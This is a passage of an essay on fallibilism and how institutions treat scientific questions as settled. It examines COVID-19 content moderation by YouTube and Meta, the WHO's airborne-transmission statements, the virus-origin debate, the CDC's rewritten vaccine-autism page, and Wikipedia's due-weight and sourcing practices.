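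Mößner finds it odd that the diversity condition might rule out scientific facts from before women could attend university. But Vickers says only that claims meeting his conditions are safe, not that all others are unsafe. Stricter conditions do, however, leave fewer cases to test the rule on. Suppose 30 claims meet them and all have survived. Even if each claim had a 9.5% chance of failing, all 30 would survive about 5% of the time, so this record couldn't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. With 300 surviving claims, the failure rate that couldn't be ruled out drops to about 1%. The communities Vickers has in mind are also fairly recent, so some false claims may not have had time to fail. Geologists took half a century to accept continental drift.

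A fairer test would fix the conditions now, use surveys like Vickers's to list the claims that meet them, and check the list in fifty years. Most of the claims would probably survive. De Melo-Martín and Harker doubt that anyone needs more than high confidence. Vickers replies that people who write climate reports have to decide when to state a finding without a confidence label. They do have to decide, but they don't need to be infallible to do so.

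### "Trust the science"

Most people can't check scientific evidence themselves, so relying on a well-founded consensus is sensible. The slogan "trust the science" causes trouble when people use it to defend a policy. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz argues that politicians turn disputes about values into disputes about science, and that more research makes these disputes harder to resolve. Each side can find sound studies that suit its aims. On GM crops, for example, plant geneticists and ecologists study different effects, and both can be right about what they study. Sarewitz wants people to argue openly about their goals first, and then ask scientists how to reach them.

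Vickers accepts part of this. In another passage that KLG quotes, he says science can't determine whether one more COVID death is worse than 10,000 more lost jobs. The Research on Research Institute's *Illuminating neglected uncertainties* goes too far by saying that any body of evidence can support contrasting actions that are "equally justified". If engineers find a bridge is about to collapse, closing it is better justified than leaving it open.

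The slogan can also make provisional advice sound proven. For decades, many doctors and baby books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. As with the old peanut advice, parents couldn't tell how little evidence supported it. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2005 that evidence available by 1970 already suggested that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies. They estimated that a proper review at the time might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK.

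Critics add that people lose trust when confident advice changes. According to Pew, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Many things could have caused that fall, but other evidence suggests that changing advice contributed. Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues surveyed 4,208 American adults in February 2022 and found that people with less trust in public health agencies mainly thought the agencies' recommendations were inconsistent and influenced by politics. In five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) found that playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for a while, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science.

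Being open about uncertainty has downsides too. Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising it sometimes reduced trust. In experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust and didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine. An official who only wants people to follow today's advice may prefer to hide its drawbacks, but she will need their trust when the advice changes.

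### Four ways to close a question

Mill considers the obvious objection that governments raise taxes and fight wars although they might be wrong, so they should also be able to ban an opinion they think is harmful. He replies that presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it true to prevent anyone from refuting it. His reply shows why it matters what people mean by "closing" a question. They could mean any of four acts, shown here for the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer.

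| Act | Example | Does fallibilism forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending inquiry | Banning studies that might contradict the link | Yes |
| Ending debate | Punishing people who deny the link | Yes |
| Ending equal time | Teaching the link without a speaker to deny it | No |
| Acting on an answer | Taxing cigarettes | No |

Banning research or dissent removes the means of finding a mistake. A funder can refuse to pay for another study without having that effect, as long as others are free to do it, and a journal can reject a bad paper without ending debate. But if every journal and employer punished dissent, the effect would be much the same as a legal ban.

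Fallibilism doesn't decide every question about free speech, because some laws restrict speech for reasons other than falsehood. Mill would allow a state to punish someone for urging the murder of a tyrant if an attempt followed and was probably connected to the urging. Germany defends its ban on Holocaust denial partly as protecting victims' dignity and public peace. Mill's argument still counts against the ban, because the ban prevents people from challenging an answer, however good the evidence for it.

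Dissenters who lose equal time can still publish, and researchers can still test their claims. Under Mill's standing invitation, anyone may try to disprove a belief, but that doesn't entitle them to half of every lesson or broadcast, and giving them half on a settled question would be false balance.

People have to act on answers that could be wrong, since doing nothing is also a choice. But fallibilism gives them a reason to prefer actions they can reverse. A government can repeal a cigarette tax, but Athens couldn't undo the execution of Socrates. Some actions also make mistakes harder to discover. If doctors give every patient a new treatment, they have no untreated group for comparison. The threshold for acting should be higher in such cases.

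## Platforms, official sources and the COVID-19 reversals

Large online platforms decide which medical claims people can see. Their staff can't research each claim, so they rely on other people's judgement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube removed videos that contradicted official health bodies. Facebook had similar bans and also paid outside fact-checkers to review posts, then showed those rated false to fewer people.

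### Rules that name an authority

A designated authority is a body whose statements a rule treats as true. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, as it stood in September 2025, banned content that risked serious harm by contradicting local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO). The rule worked in four steps:

1. A health authority published guidance, such as advice against taking ivermectin for COVID-19.
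2. YouTube turned the guidance into a list of banned claims.
3. Software and moderators compared videos, comments and links with the list.
4. YouTube removed whatever matched. A first offence usually brought a warning, and three strikes within 90 days ended the channel.

People could still describe their own experience of a vaccine or discuss the results of a particular study, as long as they weren't promoting misinformation.

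Gigafact quotes Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, telling CNN that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would break the company's policy. Under a rule like this, nobody at YouTube has to judge whether the guidance is correct, so decisions are fast and fairly predictable, and employees can't easily bend the rule to suit their own opinions. But the rule protects everything the authority publishes equally, whether it is based on fifty years of research into tobacco or on a guess from the third month of an epidemic.

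Guidance also changes. In April 2020 the WHO said there was no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the wider community, but that June it began recommending them in crowded places. In August 2021 YouTube suspended the US senator Rand Paul for a week over a video in which he said that most masks sold over the counter don't work. His claim was stronger than the WHO's earlier one, but close enough to show how much YouTube's rule depended on the date. YouTube warned that its policies might lag behind new guidance, so it could also remove a video for contradicting advice that health authorities had already dropped.

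### Rating posts one at a time

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, started its fact-checking programme in December 2016. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes the fact-checking partners' job as identifying false stories so that the company can stop them from spreading.

Meta's fact-checking partners are independent organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network or its European counterpart, according to the company's *How fact-checking works*. They choose from posts that users and software flag as suspicious, or find their own. Meta says they give priority to "provably false claims" that are timely, popular and consequential, and that its fact-checking programme isn't meant to interfere with opinion or debate.

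The fact-checker investigates the claim, publishes an article and picks a rating. Meta defines the ratings but doesn't change the fact-checkers' decisions, according to its *Content ratings fact-checkers use*. Posts rated false, altered or partly false get a warning label and reach fewer people. Those rated "missing context" generally get only the label, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. People who repeatedly share false posts face penalties on their whole account or page, but Meta didn't remove a post just because a fact-checker had rated it (Meta, 2024).

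Poynter (2025), whose parent institute runs the International Fact-Checking Network, adds that Meta notified people who had shared the post and used AI to attach the same rating to similar ones. This spread the work of a small number of people, including any mistakes, across many more posts. Facebook said that in March 2020 it put warnings on about 40 million posts using around 4,000 articles, or about 10,000 posts per article.

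A person who disagreed with a rating could correct the post or appeal, but appeals went to the organisation that had made the rating. In 2021 the medical journal *The BMJ* published an investigation into poor practices at a company that had helped run Pfizer's vaccine trial. Lead Stories, a Facebook partner, rated it "missing context". The journal's editors called the fact-check inaccurate and complained to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, but Lead Stories stood by it. The dispute was mostly over what readers might wrongly conclude from the article, which is harder to check than whether its statements were true.

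Ratings also often came late. In an email that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, a Facebook manager wrote that a rating of "false" cut a story's future views by 80%, but that the rating typically took more than three days. If a post has already had 90% of the views it will ever get, cutting the rest by 80% prevents only 8% of the total.

### Whether fact-checkers agree and labels work

Chloe Lim (2018) compared fact-checks by two American outlets, PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*, and found that they rarely examined the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods but much less on statements in the middle of the scale. Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, with only one conflict after allowing for small differences between the rating scales.

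That result may make fact-checkers look more reliable than they are, because claims that two organisations both check are often well-known hoaxes. In a harder test, Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fact-checkers to rate the same 207 articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and all three chose the same category for only about half of the articles. Fact-checkers are therefore a good guide to crude fabrications, but their ratings of disputed material depend quite a lot on who does the checking.

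Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans and found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even among people who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 13% and willingness to share by 17%. The effects may be smaller on a real platform, where people scrolling through posts can miss labels that participants in an experiment are likely to see.

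Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. A warning on an accurate post would presumably also reduce belief in it, so persuasive labels help only when the ratings are right.

### Whether COVID-19 is airborne

On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech. Droplets fall within a metre or two, so people can avoid them by keeping their distance. If the virus also floats in smaller particles, called aerosols, it can build up in a room, and people need ventilation and good masks as well.

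The next day the WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases in which nobody had reported airborne transmission. This was weak evidence, because when two people in the same room fall ill, contact tracers usually can't tell whether droplets or aerosols carried the virus between them. On the other side, a laboratory study published on 17 March had found that the virus could survive for three hours in machine-generated aerosols. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on 29 March that dozens of singers in Washington state had become ill after a choir rehearsal. Investigators later concluded that 53 of the 61 people there had probably or certainly had the disease.

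In March, none of this proved that aerosols were a major route. The WHO could have accurately said that it thought droplets mattered most and didn't yet know how much aerosols contributed.

The word "airborne" was part of the problem. Hospital specialists reserved it for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances and require staff to wear respirators, which were scarce that spring. An ordinary reader would have taken the tweet to mean that nobody could catch the virus from the air in a room.

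On 6 July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health bodies to recognise airborne spread. Three days later the WHO said it couldn't rule out short-range aerosol transmission in crowded indoor spaces. It accepted in April 2021 that aerosols could spread the virus in poorly ventilated rooms, and began calling this "airborne" spread that December. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's departing chief scientist, told *Science* in 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

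YouTube introduced its COVID-19 policy in May 2020, and the policy came to ban claims about transmission that contradicted the WHO. Read literally, the ban covered a video saying the virus was airborne. YouTube's published examples were cruder claims, such as that 5G networks caused the disease. The company doesn't publish the videos it removes, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever used the rule against people who were right about aerosols.

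### Where the virus came from

A laboratory origin can mean that scientists engineered the virus, or that they collected a natural virus which then infected someone at the lab. Evidence against engineering has little bearing on the second possibility, but politicians, journalists and some scientists often conflated the two.

Scientists were at first unsure of the virus's origin. On 1 February 2020 Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, held a call with leading virologists and noted that "there was not total agreement". In later entries, quoted in Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026), he was almost certain that the virus had evolved naturally but kept an open mind about a lab leak. He added that two possible explanations needn't be equally probable.

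The table shows what officials, scientists and Facebook did over the next 15 months.

| Date | Decision or statement | Evidence available then |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | Five scientists write in *Nature Medicine* that no laboratory scenario is plausible | The genome has no clear signs of engineering, but nobody has found the animal source or independently examined the Wuhan labs |
| 8 February 2021 | After consulting the WHO and others, Facebook bans the claim that the virus is "man-made or manufactured" | Still no animal source and no independent look at the labs |
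| 9 February 2021 | A joint WHO–China team calls a lab incident "extremely unlikely" | The team has relied largely on what the labs told it |
| 30 March 2021 | The head of the WHO says that all hypotheses remain open | The team had trouble getting raw data on early cases |
| 14 May 2021 | Eighteen scientists write in *Science* that both a natural origin and a lab accident are viable | No decisive new evidence |
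| 26 May 2021 | President Biden orders an intelligence review, and Facebook lifts its ban | News reports say that three Wuhan lab workers sought hospital care in November 2019; the lab denies it |

In February 2021 Facebook could accurately have told users that most virologists who had studied the genome thought the virus was unlikely to have been engineered. But it didn't have enough evidence to treat the question as settled, so banning the claim that the virus was engineered was premature. Facebook's reversal in May didn't show that the claim was true, because very little new evidence had appeared since February. The main change was that respected scientists and the president had said publicly that the question was open.

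The fact-checking site PolitiFact made a similar mistake. In September 2020 it gave its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", to a Fox News guest's claim that the virus was man-made. It withdrew the fact-check in May 2021, explaining that what its sources had confidently asserted was now more widely disputed.

Some American officials had taken a lab origin seriously much earlier. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure, reports in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* that Defense Intelligence Agency analysts were considering one by March 2020. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists a May 2020 assessment of whether the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the conditions for modifying such a virus. Facebook couldn't have seen that work, and it shows only that an accident was possible.

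### The origin question since 2021

The US intelligence agencies never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. In August 2021 four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, a term they use when their information is thin or fragmentary. The FBI favoured a lab incident with moderate confidence. The Energy Department joined it in 2023 with low confidence, though ProPublica reports that the two had different reasons. In January 2025 the CIA began to favour a lab origin, again with low confidence. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* reports that the agency based the change on a fresh look at old information and still considered both explanations plausible. Because most of these judgments were made with low confidence, the number of agencies on each side is weak evidence for either origin.

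In June 2025, an advisory group of 27 experts concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO (2025) says China still hadn't shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of animals sold at Wuhan's markets or information about safety at its laboratories. The group's chair said that a lab leak "could not be investigated or excluded", TerraDaily reported. One member resigned that week and three others asked the group to remove their names. In February 2026, 23 of the original members restated their position in *Nature*. In the opening, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reprinted as *COVID’s origins*, they wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, but that there could be no certainty without more data.

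The best evidence for an animal origin is that many of the earliest known patients lived near or had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Investigators later found genetic material from the virus and from susceptible animals in the same samples. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the closest known bat viruses, from southern China and Laos, are too distant to be the direct source. A lab in the same city was studying related viruses, which is suggestive, but no one has shown that the lab held the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak.

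The US government now presents a lab leak as the settled origin of COVID-19. In 2025 it replaced some of its COVID-19 information sites with a page headed "LAB LEAK", Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. DiResta reviewed them for the legal site Lawfare in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026). She found that American money had supported coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, a fact that was already public, but that no document connected that research to the pandemic virus. The intelligence agencies haven't issued a new joint conclusion since, South Asian Herald notes. A Senate hearing in July added little, because Fauci declined more than 100 times, on legal advice,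 to answer questions, as Anderson reports in *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (2026).

The origin of the virus remains contested. Someone can reasonably think an animal source is much more likely, as most of the WHO's advisers do, and still object to a rule that forbids arguing for the alternative.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

In October 2020 the scientists Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff published the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed that people at low risk live normally and build up immunity through infection, while governments protected the old and the sick. Critics writing in *The Lancet* called this "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence".

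Whether to adopt the plan was a mixed question. Its factual parts included how long immunity would last and whether a country could protect vulnerable people who lived with younger relatives. There were good reasons to doubt that such protection was possible. But people also had to decide how to weigh deaths against closed schools and lost work, which no epidemiologist could settle. Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), treated the dispute as a matter of scientific error. In an email to Fauci, he called for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal of the declaration's premises. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025.

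In April 2021, YouTube removed a discussion between the three scientists and Florida's governor because they had questioned masks for children. Its policy still bans the claim that reaching herd immunity through infection is safer than vaccination. That is a narrower, factual claim, and it doesn't describe the choice in October 2020, when no Western country had yet approved a vaccine.

### The case for acting early

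Some false claims led to deaths within days. Iranian officials counted more than 700 deaths from methanol poisoning in the first weeks of the country's epidemic, after rumours spread that alcohol could cure or prevent the disease. False claims also reached many people quickly. *Plandemic*, a video that claimed wearing a mask could activate the virus, drew more than eight million views in about a week in May 2020.

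A platform can't wait for a randomised trial in such cases. If infections double every three days, as they did in some places in March 2020, they grow about 25-fold in two weeks. The platforms also had few doctors of their own, and a moderator who defers to the WHO will usually do better than one who trusts a stranger's video.

The strength of this defence depends on the claim. The threshold for stating an answer plainly also applies to removals. If L is the harm of leaving a false claim up and R the harm of removing a true one, a platform should remove a claim only when the probability that it is false is above R / (R + L). Drinking methanol is deadly and banning posts that promote it does almost no harm, so L might be 99 times R, which puts the threshold at 1%. A false belief about the origin of the virus doesn't lead anyone to take a poison, while removing a true claim about it could help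 to prevent an investigation. If R is 19 times L, the platform should be 95% sure that a claim is false before removing it. Defenders can answer that talk of a man-made virus encouraged attacks on Asian people and threats against scientists. That raises L, but platforms can ban threats and still allow discussion of the hypothesis.

The need for speed is also a reason to criticize the WHO's statement about airborne spread. Opening a window takes little effort, so the possibility of aerosols was enough reason to recommend it in March 2020. The WHO discouraged this precaution by denying airborne spread before it had good evidence.

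Platforms can lower R by adding a label or a link instead of removing a post. If the platform turns out to be wrong, people could still read the claim and check the reasons for doubting it.

### The retreat

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would end fact-checking in the United States and use notes written by users instead (Los Angeles Times, *Meta is following X’s playbook on fact-checking*, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the programme had become "essentially a censorship tool" and that the notes wouldn't reduce a post's reach, according to Fox News.

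Conservatives received more penalties on social media, but this alone doesn't show bias. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) found that conservative users on Twitter shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people had judged which sites were low-quality. A neutral rule against sharing such links would therefore have penalised conservatives more often. Fact-checkers can still be biased in which claims they choose or how they rate ambiguous ones.

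YouTube began dropping its COVID-19 rules in 2023. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that YouTube would let people return if it had banned them under COVID-19 or election rules that no longer applied. A pilot scheme that began the next month let them apply to start new channels but didn't automatically restore their old ones.

The platforms have only partly retreated. Under the version of Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* online in August 2026, people outside the United States could still lose reach when a fact-checker rated their posts false. The same post could therefore be penalized in France but not in Texas. YouTube has retired its separate COVID-19 rules, but it still removes medical claims that contradict a "local health authority". By April 2026 it had removed the WHO from this rule, without giving a reason on the policy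 page.

### When the authority changes its position

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) website used to state that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the agency rewrote the page. *Autism and Vaccines* now calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research hasn't ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism.

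No study can rule out every possible effect, however small or rare. If safety required such proof, the agency could hardly call any medicine safe. Demanding it is the "impossible expectations" technique that tobacco companies used in 1954.

The CDC does have a narrower point, because researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine far more than some others. A 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. An accurate page could have explained that the evidence is strongest for MMR. The CDC acknowledges that official reviews found no association between MMR and autism and rated the strength of the evidence as high, but it then criticises the studies behind those reviews.

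The agency also picks out unfavourable results from favourable studies. A 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children looked for links between aluminium in vaccines and 50 conditions and found no overall increase in autism or other developmental disorders. The CDC cites a supplementary analysis of children born from 2007 to 2018, in which each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. Testing 50 conditions at the usual 5% threshold should produce two or three "significant" results by chance, and subgroup analyses produce more.

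The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed above the new text with an asterisk. In a footnote that was still there in April 2026, the CDC said it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped to confirm Kennedy. In July, after the agency changed the page, Cassidy said he would support the nominee to run the CDC, Funk reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (2026). In the footnote, the CDC now says that scientists haven't identified the root causes of autism, and the claim it added in November remains. Anyone who treats the page as an authority has to choose between its heading and its first paragraph, which conflict because of a political bargain.

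Medical bodies rejected the change. Pharmacy Times reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. A WHO committee reviewed 31 recent studies that December and again found no causal link. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, called on the CDC to withdraw the text. Brown reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026) that by August 2026 many paediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and some were writing their own. The health department's own research had still produced no evidence of a link that month, according to Seitz and Armour in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026).

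The CDC's change to its website didn't reopen the question of whether vaccines cause autism, because the agency had no new study that overturned the old ones. But under a rule that follows an authority, the lack of new evidence makes no difference. If the CDC counts as the local health authority in the United States, a paediatrician who posts a video saying vaccines don't cause autism is contradicting official guidance.

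YouTube hasn't applied its rule that way in its published examples. Its list of banned claims still includes "the MMR vaccine causes autism" and the claim that an approved vaccine will cause autism. Treating these claims as false is right on the evidence, but YouTube can no longer justify it simply by pointing to the CDC. It could rely on the WHO, which it has removed from the rule, or on health authorities in other countries. Either way, someone at YouTube has to decide which authority to believe, and the rule was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

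## How Wikipedia decides what is settled

Wikipedia's volunteer editors report what reliable sources have published and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, a principle Wikipedia calls due weight. They aren't meant to apply the epistemic criterion themselves by judging the arguments. They also don't have to treat any single body as right, so when the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, they could weigh the new text against everything else published on the subject.

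### From a claim to a sentence

An editor who wants to add a claim goes through roughly these steps:

1. Find published sources that cover the claim.
2. Rank them by type and discard the unreliable ones.
3. Check whether the remaining sources disagree.
4. State the claim as fact, attribute it to the people who hold it, or leave it out.

In a 2003 email, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a test for the last two steps. Wikipedia's neutrality policy still includes a paraphrase of it.

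| Standing of the view | How to recognise it | What editors do |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Standard reference works support it | State it as fact, unless reliable sources seriously dispute it |
| Significant minority | It is easy to name prominent supporters | Attribute it and give it proportionate space |
| Tiny minority | Neither is true | Leave it out, except in an article about the view itself |

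Wikipedia counts only views found in reliable sources, so an idea with millions of believers can still be a tiny-minority view. Wales added that such a view doesn't belong even if it is true and the editor can prove it. By design, this rule makes Wikipedia late to cover some discoveries. Editors following it in 1982 would have left out Marshall and Warren's discovery of stomach bacteria.

Homeopaths dilute substances, often until not one molecule is likely to remain. An editor looking for sources on whether these remedies work better than a placebo might find a manufacturer's website and a newspaper story about a patient who recovered. She might also find a 1997 *Lancet* analysis of 89 trials, in which Klaus Linde and colleagues found an effect beyond placebo, and a 2015 review by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which found no reliable evidence that homeopathy works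 for any condition.

Wikipedia has a stricter sourcing guideline for medicine because bad medical information can harm readers. Editors should prefer reviews of many studies, and guidance from major medical bodies, to single trials and news reports. This rules out the website and the newspaper story. Linde's analysis is the right type of source, but editors should also prefer recent ones. In 1999 Linde and colleagues reported that better trials showed less benefit and that their earlier analysis had probably overestimated the effect.

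The preference for recent reviews doesn't always favour the sceptics. In 2023 Harald Hamre and colleagues reviewed earlier meta-analyses in an established journal and concluded that homeopathy outperforms placebo. Here the editor needs the fringe-theories guideline, which covers ideas far from the mainstream view in their field. It requires her to judge a theory's importance from sources independent of its supporters. Several of Hamre's co-authors work in alternative medicine, and major health bodies have reached the opposite conclusion. She could mention the review and attribute it, but she shouldn't use it to present the question as open.

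A Wikipedia editor who wants to write that scientists agree about homeopathy needs a source that reports the agreement. The editor can't infer a consensus from ten negative trials, because Wikipedia bans original research. In 2017 a body representing Europe's national science academies found no robust evidence that homeopathy works for any disease. The editor could cite that finding as the academies' conclusion, but not as a source for the claim that nearly all scientists agree.

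The final wording also depends on the article. In 2020 the one on homeopathy began by calling it "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine", as Steinsson (2023) notes in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*. Editors describe such a sentence as being in Wikipedia's own voice, because it doesn't attribute the judgement to anyone. The article should also explain what homeopaths believe and attribute those beliefs to them, but an article on asthma shouldn't mention homeopathy as a treatment.

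To avoid repeating the same arguments, editors keep a list of sources they have repeatedly discussed. Ratings range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means editors generally can't cite the source for facts. They deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, in 2017 and another 38 sources over the next four years. Some ratings depend on the subject. In 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but roughly reliable on antisemitism when Israel isn't involved.

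### When editors disagree

If an editor objects to a change, they usually reverse it and discuss it with other editors on the article's talk page. The earlier version normally stays until they reach a consensus. If they can't, they can ask for help on a noticeboard, where people who don't work on that article will see the dispute. They can also open a request for comment, a public discussion that usually lasts about a month. An editor who wasn't involved then closes it and states the result.

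The closing editor is supposed to weigh arguments by how well they follow Wikipedia's policies, so a majority with poor arguments can lose. But Steinsson reports that a change usually needs about two-thirds of the votes, from people who show that they know the rules.

An Arbitration Committee, which had 15 elected members in October 2025, handles the worst disputes. It rules on editors' conduct, such as repeatedly reversing each other's work, and not on what an article should say. It can therefore ban someone from a subject and leave everything that person wrote in place. Its rulings still affect articles indirectly by changing who can take part in disputes over them.

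### How editors came to read the same rule differently

The early article on homeopathy set out what advocates and critics said, and took neither side. Editors already had a neutrality policy, but they took it to mean describing every controversy without taking part in it.

Steinsson, a political scientist, studied how that reading changed. He classified the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, using the version from the end of each year. His five categories run from treating a fringe view as normal, through presenting a live controversy, to stating in Wikipedia's own voice that the view is wrong. Between 2001 and 2020 the articles moved clearly towards rejecting the fringe view, and none became more favourable to it.

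He then read the archived arguments and tracked what happened to editors who had voted in disputes over fringe subjects. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mainly punished editors who were lenient towards fringe views. Others on that side lost arguments and left, which made the next vote easier for their opponents to win. By 2017, many of those who had blocked earlier attempts to ban sources had left, and the vote against the *Daily Mail* succeeded.

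The shift began long before the 2016 alarm about "fake news", which Steinsson considers as a possible explanation. He doubts that newcomers caused it, since they have to learn the rules from experienced editors and tend to lose disputes with them. The Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules, yet its articles supported pseudohistory. The result therefore depends on the people who interpret the neutrality policy as well as on its wording.

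All 63 articles involve fringe views, so the study can't show whether editors also became too confident about contested questions. Steinsson groups conservatives with supporters of pseudoscience in the lenient camp, and they may have left for different reasons. The change corrected a false balance on homeopathy. But if the people who left had been right, the same process would have entrenched a mistake, and fewer people would have been left to point it out.

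### Circular reasoning and Sanger's alternative

Critics call the procedure circular, because editors choose which sources are reliable and then report that reliable sources agree. The ratings do matter a lot. For example, editors rate *The New York Times* as reliable and the *New York Post* as unreliable. If the *Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *Post* disagrees, editors can now state the *Times*'s description as fact. Under the earlier reading of the policy, they would have attributed each view to its newspaper.

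The reasoning is circular only if editors rate a source by whether they like its conclusions. They are supposed to look at whether it checks facts and corrects errors, which anyone can examine, and bias alone isn't a reason to exclude it. This is a good defence of rejecting a newspaper that invents stories, but it is weaker when two newspapers get the facts right and disagree about a label such as "conspiracy theory". The criticism applies less to the medical guideline because it ranks types of study without regard to their results. If large trials of homeopathy had found that it worked, reviews of them would have counted in homeopathy's favour.

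Larry Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and has become one of its harshest critics. He points out that his last draft of the neutrality policy, from January 2002, forbade articles to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He wants to restore that approach, abolish source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. Taken literally, the 2002 wording would require editors to stay neutral whenever anyone disagrees. This is the behavioural criterion, and it would require neutrality on Holocaust denial. If Wikipedia allowed competing articles, editors wouldn't have to choose a side, but a reader who wants to know whether homeopathy works would get two answers and no help choosing between them.

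Editors banned Sanger indefinitely in June 2026, after he promoted a plan for a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" to his followers. They decided he was canvassing, or recruiting outsiders to influence Wikipedia's content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Bandler (2026) reports in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* that Sanger denies this and called the process a "kangaroo court".

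Britta Gustafson, an editor for 25 years, defends the decision in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). She writes that Sanger was free to propose the project, but that selective invitations let people rig a discussion. That is a good reason for the rule, since numbers matter in these discussions. But the rule also makes the departures that Steinsson describes hard to reverse, because a group that has lost most of its members can't recruit more.

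### The article on genocide in Gaza

In July 2024 editors renamed the article "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" to "Gaza genocide". Supporters of the new title argued that there was a broad academic consensus and cited Holocaust historians, genocide scholars and legal experts, according to Ynet's *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide*.

By late 2025 the article described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing that judgement to anyone. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that Wales objected on the talk page on 2 November that the claim of genocide was "highly contested". He suggested opening with a sentence saying that governments, charities and legal bodies had either made the charge or rejected it. Some news outlets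 wrongly reported that he had locked the page. An administrator had locked it five days earlier, and Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* confirms that it was already locked when he commented.

One editor asked Wales why the opinions of governments and commentators should count as much as those of the United Nations and human rights scholars. He replied that neutrality required it, because major governments and others were debating the issue. This is a poor argument under Wikipedia's rules, because due weight depends on reliable sources, and power doesn't make a government a reliable source.

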